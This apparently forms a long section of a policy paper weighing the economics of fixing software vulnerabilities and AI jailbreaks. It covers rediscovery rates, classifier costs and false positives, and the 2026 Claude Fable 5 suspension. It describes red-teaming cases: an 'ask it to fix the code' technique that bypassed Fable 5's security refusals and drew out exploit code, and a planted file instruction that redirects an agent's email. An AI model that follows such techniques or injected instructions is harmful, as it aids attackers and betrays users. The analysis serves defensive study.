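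In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used developers' own records of reported vulnerabilities. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. For the three largest products, they included only flaws of high or critical severity.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
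| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscovered flaws were reported a second time within about a month. After three months, the rediscovery rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with RAND's 0.87%.

Much of the gap comes from who was searching. People who report flaws in Chrome are searching the same product, often for the same rewards and with similar tools. Herr and colleagues also count cases where one of the two finders was Google's automated testing system. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that would work in an attack. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups like this look for different vulnerabilities and use different techniques from people who search in order to publish. For instance,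 automated testing and manual analysis often find different flaws.

Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only between the first report and the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is public. RAND's outsiders had years to rediscover a flaw. This difference in time ought to push the figures the other way, so the two groups of searchers may differ even more than the percentages suggest.

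RAND's figures are also hard to reconcile. If exploits die at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, about 13% should die each year, more than twice the 5.76% that Ablon and Bogart report. The figures probably conflict because they calculated them differently. They based the life expectancy on 127 exploits whose status and discovery date were known. The annual rate is a median across years, and the stock of exploits used to calculate it includes some whose status they could not establish. An annual rate of 13% would be close to the figures for Chrome and Firefox, so 6% is not a settled rate for the kind of flaw that governments collect.

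The public records also have errors. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues counted many Chrome duplicates that Google's testing system had generated by itself. They also counted some Firefox duplicates that were not severe enough or did not come from two different parties. After they removed these and added newer records, both rates were about three percentage points lower. Some of the remaining duplicates may not be independent, because researchers watch where successful colleagues are looking. Other duplicates never reach the records. Two teams found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them. OpenSSL's duplicate rate of 3.5% probably reflects its record-keeping more than the software.

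Neither study's data include second finders who keep a flaw secret. If a foreign intelligence service found one of BUSBY's flaws and used it carefully, the flaw would still count as undiscovered by others. These silent finders matter most in Rescorla's formula.

If every flaw were equally easy to find, a rediscovery rate of 12.7% would mean that the other finders had covered about an eighth of the supply in the time they had. The true supply is probably larger, because searchers tend to find the same easy flaws. Data that Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, gave Herr and colleagues fit this explanation. Finders rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, which are presumably harder to find, and 28.1% of those one severity level down.

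Even so, these rates are too high to support the extreme version of the plentiful view, in which fixing a flaw almost never takes it away from anyone else. Google recorded 287 serious vulnerabilities in Android in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 6%, other people would have found 17 of them. At 21.9%, they would have found 63, so about one fix in five would have removed a flaw that somebody else also had.

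A low rate is harder to interpret because, as Ablon and Bogart point out, it may mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both. These possibilities have opposite implications for whether to fix a flaw, because an attacker can quickly replace it if others are numerous and easy to find, but needs another long search if they are well hidden.

RAND's evidence on that cost is incomplete. Once BUSBY had a vulnerability, it took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. The records do not include the time spent finding the vulnerability, which people in the business said was usually longer. Ablon and Bogart nevertheless conclude that "any serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target". A serious attacker here means something like a government or a well-organised criminal group, and many others could not afford what such a buyer can.

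Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, take up that sentence and add that the opponents are sentient, unlike metal fatigue or stray particles. This is a fair objection to all the statistical models borrowed from engineering, because an attacker who loses one flaw can choose where to look for the next.

### The surge of 2026

Human effort limited the rate of discovery in nearly all of this work, but AI has since loosened that limit. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, credits AI with most of the increase. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than it had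 in any earlier full year, and that Microsoft also credits language models.

Most of these flaws probably already existed, and nobody had had the time to find them. Developers did add a great deal of new code, but the world's software is unlikely to have become twice as faulty within a year. If most of the flaws were old, the supply was large compared with the number people had been removing, much as Schneier supposed.

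The surge in discoveries doesn't show how many flaws remain, because a more powerful search finds more at first whether few or many are left. The number found in later years, with similar tools and effort and in code that developers have left alone, will be more informative. Finding a flaw also doesn't reduce the supply until somebody fixes it, and many of the flaws that AI has found are still unfixed.

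VulnCheck found that the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, or about 1,400 out of a total of 100,000. Since the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too. Defenders now find flaws faster, but this has evidently not left attackers short of them so far. The figures don't show whether attackers found these flaws themselves, perhaps with AI, or learned of them from the announcements, as Rescorla feared.

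AI may also change the rediscovery rate. Herr and colleagues remark that malicious parties are more likely to be using a tool when it is widely available. If thousands of people use the same few models to search the same program, they may well find the same flaws in the same order. More overlap would raise p in Rescorla's formula and strengthen the case for fixing first. It would also make an unfixed flaw more dangerous, because someone else might find it within days.

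### What the next jailbreak costs

No record of jailbreaks is as complete as the one for software vulnerabilities, so the evidence about their supply is mostly about how much effort it takes to find them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most useful measurements, because its testers have attacked successive models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one. CNAS reports that in April 2026 they found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

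Developers increased the search time about fortyfold in half a year, from ten minutes to seven hours, which is good evidence against the claim that the next jailbreak must always take little work to find. But seven hours is still only one working day for a skilled person, or $1,400 at an assumed $200 an hour. At the same rate, the 1,700 hours that testers spent on an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak would cost $340,000. Attackers would face very different decisions against these two defences, even though each may have an unlimited number of holes.

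These figures are for a first jailbreak. The argument against fixing depends on how long the same testers would need to find another after the developer had fixed what they found. If the first took seven hours and the next took another seven, that would suggest a large supply that the fix barely reduced, whereas seventy hours would suggest that the fix had blocked much of what the testers knew how to find.

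FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, reported tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it examined. Fixing one would leave an attacker with dozens of others if they are really separate, but a good fix could remove many at once if they are rewordings of a few techniques. The difference between models also suggests that the supply of jailbreaks depends on how a developer has defended its model, not just on properties that language models share.

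For prompt injection, the largest body of evidence comes from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which contestants attacked 22 AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions, in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules, or about one in 30. At that average rate, and if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 21 tries. The measured results were similar, with nearly all the agents breaking most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

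The competition's sixty thousand successful prompts represent fewer than sixty thousand distinct flaws, because contestants reuse what works. A software company would file most of the prompts as duplicates. The competition is therefore a much better measure of how easy an attack is than of how many different attacks exist.

Zou and colleagues found that attacks written for one model or task often work on others. Such an attack resembles a flaw in a shared component such as Log4j, where one discovery exposes many products. But Apache could write one patch for everybody, whereas each AI developer has to train its own defence, so an attack can stay useful after the first developer has dealt with it. They also found that larger and more capable models were not much more robust, so developers can't count on the supply of attacks shrinking as models improve.

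Transfer also affects how useful past searching is when a developer releases a new model. OpenBSD grew safer because most of its code stayed the same for years while people found and fixed its flaws. A language model may have a successor within months, and new training can change every weight. If jailbreaks didn't carry over at all, each release would start with a fresh supply and past searching would be useless. Attacks often do carry over between models, so some of that searching probably remains useful, because a developer can train the new model against the old attacks, but it is unclear how much.

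In another respect, hosted models are better placed than software. Their developers can often fix a flaw without revealing it, since users have nothing to install and attackers have no patch to study. Rescorla noted that his calculations change when this is possible, though he thought it generally wasn't for open-source programs. Publication costs then become small. If C_pub is a twentieth of C_priv, fixing is worthwhile once p exceeds about 5%, before counting the cost of the fix itself and of any harmless requests it blocks. A rediscovery rate like those for Chrome or Firefox would be high enough.

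Nobody seems to have published how often people independently find the same jailbreak. Competitions and bounty programmes must receive many duplicates, but these are informative only if the finders worked independently and somebody has decided what counts as the same jailbreak. In a proper test, two teams would work separately on the same version of a model, with the same forbidden requests and the same number of hours. The developer would then build a fix using only one team's jailbreaks and see how many of the other team's still worked.

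If few of the jailbreaks survived, either the supply would be small enough for fixing to make a real difference, or the two teams had the same ideas. The developer could check for shared ideas by recruiting a third team with a different background. If most survived and each had taken an hour to find, the case against fixing would look strong. But if each had taken weeks, fixing would still create a lot of work for attackers.

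Developers of hosted models could also measure how often attackers rediscover a flaw without disclosing it, which no software study has managed to do. A developer could fix a jailbreak that its own staff had found, keep it secret, and count how many outsiders later tried it and failed. The fix would already be in place, so the study would not expose anyone to that jailbreak.

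## What a fix consists of and what it costs

Rescorla's formula compares the damage attackers do with and without publication of a flaw, but it leaves out the cost of the fix. That cost can be large enough to change whether publication is worthwhile, even for a flaw that attackers would certainly have found.

Most of the spending on a software vulnerability happens once. The React Team published its patch four days after Davidson's report, and Apache's volunteers took sixteen days to patch Log4j. Customers then have to test the patch, which may break programs that relied on the old behaviour, and install it everywhere. One US department spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, which would come to $3.3 million at an assumed $100 an hour. Once the patch is installed, the flaw is gone, and the program usually runs about as fast as before.

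A few software fixes have running costs. The patches for Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws disclosed in 2018, slowed some programs down, and Vercel's firewall had to inspect every request to the websites behind it. Fixing a jailbreak is usually more like running that firewall than patching Log4j, because the developer pays for extra computing on every request and the fix blocks some harmless users for as long as it runs.

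### Ways to fix a jailbreak

The quickest fix is to lower a classifier's threshold. A classifier scores each request or answer for how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering the threshold takes little work and stops more jailbreaks, but it also blocks more harmless requests because the classifier is no better at telling the two apart.

Developers can improve a classifier by retraining it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic do this. They write a list, which they call a constitution, of subjects to allow and block. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each subject, and software creates more examples by translating, rewording and disguising them. The researchers then train the classifier on these examples. To cover a new subject, the developer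 edits the list, generates new examples and trains again. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false positives, as did classifiers trained on more data, so a developer can also improve accuracy by using more computing power.

Retraining the main model adds no computing per request, but it changes weights that affect every answer, so the developer has to test the whole model again. It may also achieve less than adding classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the prompts that testers had written to get past their classifiers on several versions of a model. A version without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a version with it to about 14%. Adding a classifier that checks requests cut this to 2%, and adding a second one that checks answers cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training probably made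 so little difference partly because the testers had often disguised their requests.

Some apparent jailbreaks need only an ordinary software patch. One tester seemed to have beaten the whole system, but only because a programming error let the system send up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Correcting that error removes the flaw completely.

### Computing costs and refusal rates

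The first version of Anthropic's classifiers was robust, but it was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In an automated test using requests about chemical weapons, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

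The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 0.55%. The rate also depends on how much the developer wants to block. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to a wider list that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

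A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* because testers had found two kinds of attack that evaded it. Their new classifier reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers.

They cut this extra computation in two steps. First, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a larger one. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

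| System | Computing, compared with the original classifiers | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found serious jailbreaks least often, per attempt, in the final system, so the reduction in computing did not come from weaker protection. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the computing that system uses at roughly 1% of what is needed to run the model. This fits the table, because 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%.

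Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025 to 0.05%. Most of that drop seems to come from different thresholds and test conditions rather than better design. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the original design again with their own thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third.

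Suppose a developer spends one cent on computing for each of 10 million requests, or $100,000 in all. Classifiers that add 23.7% cost $23,700, and classifiers that add 1% cost $1,000. Suppose also that each false positive costs a user $1, or two minutes of work at $30 an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, users lose about $38,000 in total, and at 0.05% they lose about $5,000. In both cases, users lose more than the developer spends on the classifiers, and their loss shows up in the developer's accounts only if they leave.

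### How many harmless requests a fix blocks

Suppose 1,000 of those 10 million requests are harmful, and the developer's classifier catches 95% of them. A fix that raises the catch rate to 99% stops 40 more. If the fix also raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, it blocks about 20,000 more harmless requests, or 500 for each additional harmful request it stops.

In general, the number of extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped is

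(rise in false positive rate ÷ rise in catch rate) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests).

In this example, the ratio is (0.002 ÷ 0.04) × 9,999, so the fix blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. The first factor, which describes the fix, is only 0.05. The ratio is large because harmful requests are rare. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the same fix would block about 5,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped.

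Whether 500 false positives for each harmful request stopped is too many depends on what the request could lead to. If a false positive costs $1, the fix is worthwhile when stopping one harmful request prevents more than $500 of expected damage. Stopping a request for help with a biological weapon could meet that threshold even if only one in a million such requests led to an attack, provided the attack would do more than $500 million of damage. Stopping a request for an insulting poem would not prevent $500 of damage, so a developer has good reason to use different thresholds for different subjects.

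The first classifier is likely to be much better value than the last improvement. In the automated test, the guarded model blocked about 95% of jailbreaks and the unguarded one 14%. If a model received 1,000 harmful requests and 10 million harmless ones, the classifiers would stop about 810 more of the harmful requests at those rates. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, they would also block 38,000 harmless requests, or about 47 for each additional harmful one stopped. If a system with a 0.05% false positive rate caught the same share of harmful requests, it would block about six harmless requests for each one.

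Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent, the fix raises the number needed for a 50% chance of success from 14 to 69. The extra attempts matter most if the developer closes accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier, but false positives make this difficult. In the example, the fix lowers the share of blocked requests that are harmful from 9% to about 3%, so closing accounts after a single blocked request would mostly affect innocent people.

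Averages also don't show which users are most affected. If all 30,000 false positives were among the 100,000 requests about biology, biologists would have 30% of their requests blocked and other users would be unaffected. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers refused harmless questions more often when they were about chemistry.

A developer can reduce the harm from each false positive as well as the number of false positives. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older, less capable model. Most people with a harmless question then get some answer, though professionals who need the stronger model may gain little from this.

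### Side effects near the fixed flaw

Software developers run a standard set of tests on a patched program to check whether the patch broke anything. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a comparable test for jailbreak fixes. They collected 400 harmful answers from eight open-weight models and, for each answer, generated 29 requests similar to the one that had produced it. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten were harmless. Five of the harmless requests kept the structure of the original request, and the other five reused its alarming words in an innocent question.

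They then tried four methods of activation steering on four of the models to push them towards refusing. Activation steering adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. A good fix would make the model refuse the original request and its harmful variants but still answer the harmless variants. The table shows how much the results differed between methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects.

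| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |

AdaSteer and AST stopped almost the same share of harmful requests, but AST also made the model refuse 72% of the harmless ones. A developer who measured only the jailbreaks would have thought the two fixes equally good. The exam would have revealed AST's damage, since accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, but not CAST's. CAST lowered accuracy by only half a point but reduced the share of harmless requests answered by 22 points. With AlphaSteer, the model still answered nearly all the harmless requests but lost ten points on the exam. A developer therefore needs both tests, because a fix can do serious damage that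 only one of them detects.

None of the methods removed the flaw from any of the four models. The best result came from applying AST to another small model, which then refused 95.6% of the harmful requests. Even without a fix, the models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful requests that were slightly different versions of one they had answered. One would expect this inconsistency with a distributional flaw.

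These side effects are probably worse than those ordinary users would see. The main tests used small models and only one kind of fix, and Canesse and colleagues chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Refusing 72% of such requests could still mean refusing a tiny share of all traffic. Conversely, the production rate for Anthropic's classifiers, 0.05% over all traffic, doesn't show how often they block a toxicologist's legitimate questions.

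### Cutting off the action in a prompt injection

Developers can also make successful prompt injections rarer by training models and classifiers to resist them, with the same kinds of cost. In the public competition that Zou and colleagues described, about one attempt in 30 succeeded. If better training cut that to one in 300, an attacker would need about 208 attempts for an even chance of success instead of 21. That might not deter an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

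The alternative, which David C recommends, is to set limits outside the model on what it can do if it is fooled. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. A quarantined model reads the emails, web pages and files, but has no tools and cannot change the plan. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

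Suppose a user asks the system to send a report to a colleague, but a file contains an instruction to send it to a stranger. The instruction may fool the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address. But the software records that the address came from an untrusted file, and a rule can forbid sending private documents to such an address. Repeating the attack does not help, because the rule does not depend on a model's judgement. However, the protection depends on the quality of the rules, and someone has to write them for each tool.

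CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents with prompt injections planted in the data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it was much more secure than defences such as marking which text is untrusted, and it lost comparatively little usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL performed the tasks comparably to an unprotected system.

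The loss affects particular kinds of work. Because the privileged model writes its plan without reading the data, it will do poorly on a request such as "do whatever this email asks", where the right actions depend on the email's contents. A rule may also block an action the user wanted, or require the user to approve it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that these losses will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. A customer can at least know in advance which tasks the system will not do, whereas a classifier's false positives are hard to predict.

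CaMeL limits the actions an attacker can make the system take, but an injected instruction can still make the quarantined model produce a false summary, which the user may act on. The actions CaMeL limits usually cause greater losses than false summaries do.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Blocking an action does not help when the answer itself is harmful. The case of Claude Fable 5 shows how expensive a fix can become when the same answer helps both attackers and defenders.

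Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing those abilities. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the safeguards.

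Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. They gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted some. It refused to review the code for security problems but would fix it, which required finding the vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed the finding in a call with the White House, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*.

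On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government cited national security. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and get around the safeguards against malicious use. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had angered the administration by consulting an expert it considered a political opponent.

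That expert was Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and served on the Cyber Safety Review Board. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Defenders need a model that will repair faulty code, explain each repair and check that it worked. Amazon's prompts succeeded because they were requests for this kind of help. A model that refused them would be worse at repairing software, while attackers could turn to other models, including foreign and open-weight ones that US export controls cannot restrict. By 15 June, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls.

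Anthropic also denied that the technique had given attackers anything new. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The company classed the jailbreak as minor.

This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is. The examples used vulnerabilities that were already public or planted by the researchers, and a weak model may find those as easily as a strong one. The government's worry makes more sense for code that nobody has examined, where the strongest model might find flaws that others miss. To settle this, someone would have to use the technique on such code and compare the results with those of models already available to attackers.

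Anthropic then trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It told users that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

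Moussouris was right that the fix would hurt defenders, since debugging is the work she wanted to protect, but she was wrong if she meant that no fix could stop the technique. Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the increase in false positives, so nobody outside the company can work out how many programmers the fix obstructs for each attacker it stops. If attackers could get the same help from Claude Haiku 4.5, even a small increase would be hard to justify on the grounds of preventing harm. The fix may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic because it helped bring the model back.

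The suspension probably disrupted users more than the classifier did in those weeks, since it blocked every request, harmless or not. Anthropic also took on lasting commitments. It promised the government earlier access to new models, began setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and started work with other companies on a common severity scale.

### Biology requests and the November release pause

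Fable 5's biology safeguards were much blunter than those for computer security. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and its classifiers could not reliably distinguish requests for such help from legitimate research. Anthropic therefore launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. The classifiers sent users' questions about their laboratory results or biology homework to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

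On 7 August the company announced a narrower classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, with advice from outside experts, to describe harmless uses in detail. They had then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

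The fall suggests that most of the original blocking was unnecessary once Anthropic had a better classifier. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful requests and research with dangerous uses, but it did not publish catch rates for the old and new classifiers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

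Anthropic plans to give approved researchers separate access for the remaining professional work. This would help by changing the mix of requests in the formula. If harmful requests are much rarer among approved biologists than among the public, blocking the biologists' requests prevents little harm and obstructs a lot of useful work. Anthropic would have to pay to check applicants, and a malicious person who passed the check would face weaker safeguards.

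By November, Anthropic would no longer rely on broad blocking for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its classifiers against misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches.

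Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic would also delay the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. The company plans for the training delay to last at least six weeks and may extend it. The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no stated end date.

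The work also takes skilled people away from other projects. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). At an assumed $500,000 a year each, 100 such employees cost $50 million a year, though many will work on problems other than jailbreaks.

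Holding back a model prevents the public from misusing it, but also denies it to every legitimate user. This can be the better choice when a model is very dangerous and its classifier is poor, because a threshold strict enough to be safe would block much of the useful work anyway. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards in the meantime, Anthropic loses customers, and attackers can use the rival's model instead. Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could happen soon.

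## How quickly a fix reaches users

The harm a flaw does also depends on how long attackers can use it. The relevant intervals are the times from report to fix, from fix to installation, and from publication to the first attack.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to a software company, which takes ten days to write a patch and then publishes the flaw and the patch together. Attackers start using the flaw three days later, and a customer installs the patch 87 days after publication, so the customer is exposed for 84 days. If the company had written the patch in five days, the publication, the attacks and the installation would all have come five days earlier, and the customer would still have been exposed for 84 days. The faster patch would have helped only against people who already knew about the flaw. If the customer had installed the patch in half the time, the exposure would have fallen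 to about 40 days.

The three days and the 87 days are recent estimates for flaws that attackers exploit. Most of the delay therefore comes after the maker has finished the patch, at least when it has the staff to write one promptly.

### The backlog of flaws found by AI

Many software makers lack the staff to handle flaws. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, companies and open-source projects use Anthropic's strongest models to look for flaws in their software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, reports flaws to the maintainers and keeps a public ledger of the results.

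*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 fixes out of 5,087 reported flaws for the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that maintainers have released patches for all 629, but only 217 of them are marked as fixed in the ledger. Depending on the count, between 88% and 96% of the reported flaws had no patch.

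The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

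Not all of these reports describe real flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those, but Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is a harsh critic of the project, but Anthropic also says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

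Because of the large number of reports from all sources, curl's maintainers have also changed when flaws become public. Since 26 October, they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, KIberblick writes. Anyone can now read about such a flaw before a fix exists.

Companies that pay programmers to maintain their software are coping better than volunteer maintainers, because they have staff they can assign to fix flaws. In May Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put over five times as many patches as usual into its latest release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

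Attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company and knew of attacks on only two of them. But most of the unfixed flaws are still secret, so attackers would have to find them independently.

### How slowly users install patches

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used five years of data from 8.4 million Windows computers to follow the patching of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten common programs, including browsers and document readers. For 77% of the vulnerabilities, computers started to receive the patch within a week before or after the flaw was published. But patches took a median of 45 days to reach half the vulnerable computers. When a working attack appeared, typically no more than 14% of them had the patch.

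Knowing about security shortened the delay but didn't remove it. Half of security analysts' computers had a patch after 18 days, compared with 24 days for software developers. Automatic updating worked better. Of the ten programs, only Chrome, which updated itself, got patches to 90% of vulnerable computers for more than nine in ten groups of flaws.

Some computers also stayed vulnerable after their owners had updated, because they had a second, unpatched copy of the program or another unpatched program containing the same faulty component. When two programs shared a flaw, their makers released patches up to 118 days apart, so attackers could use the first patch to work out how to attack the other program.

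Organisations still take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days to patch others, according to data from the rating agency Moody's reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The data, from February 2026, cover flaws published over the previous two years. They don't show that patching has slowed since Nappa and colleagues' study, because that study looked at different programs and kinds of user.

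Verizon's annual report on data breaches shows that fixing has slowed recently. As quoted by the security company Eclypsium, the report found that organisations completely fixed 26% of the known exploited flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43, which presumably excludes the 74% of flaws they had not completely fixed.

Fixes for phones go through another stage. Android is built on Linux, a free operating system whose developers publish their patches as they write them. Google has to copy each patch into its own version of Linux, and then phone makers have to include that version in an update. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured both steps for 17 flaws they had shown to be exploitable on Android. The patches that reached Google's versions of Linux took a median of 21.5 days to get there. It took a median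 of 181 days for patches to reach the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10, which Google makes itself.

The 181-day figure comes from only eight pairs of a flaw and a phone model. Nine other pairs were still unpatched at the end of the study, after a median of at least 154 days. A phone can get regular updates and still miss a fix, because it may stay on an older version of Linux that receives only selected patches. Google had a corrected version ready for one flaw on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still running an uncorrected version 76 days and three updates later. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins, so there may have been little pressure to hurry.

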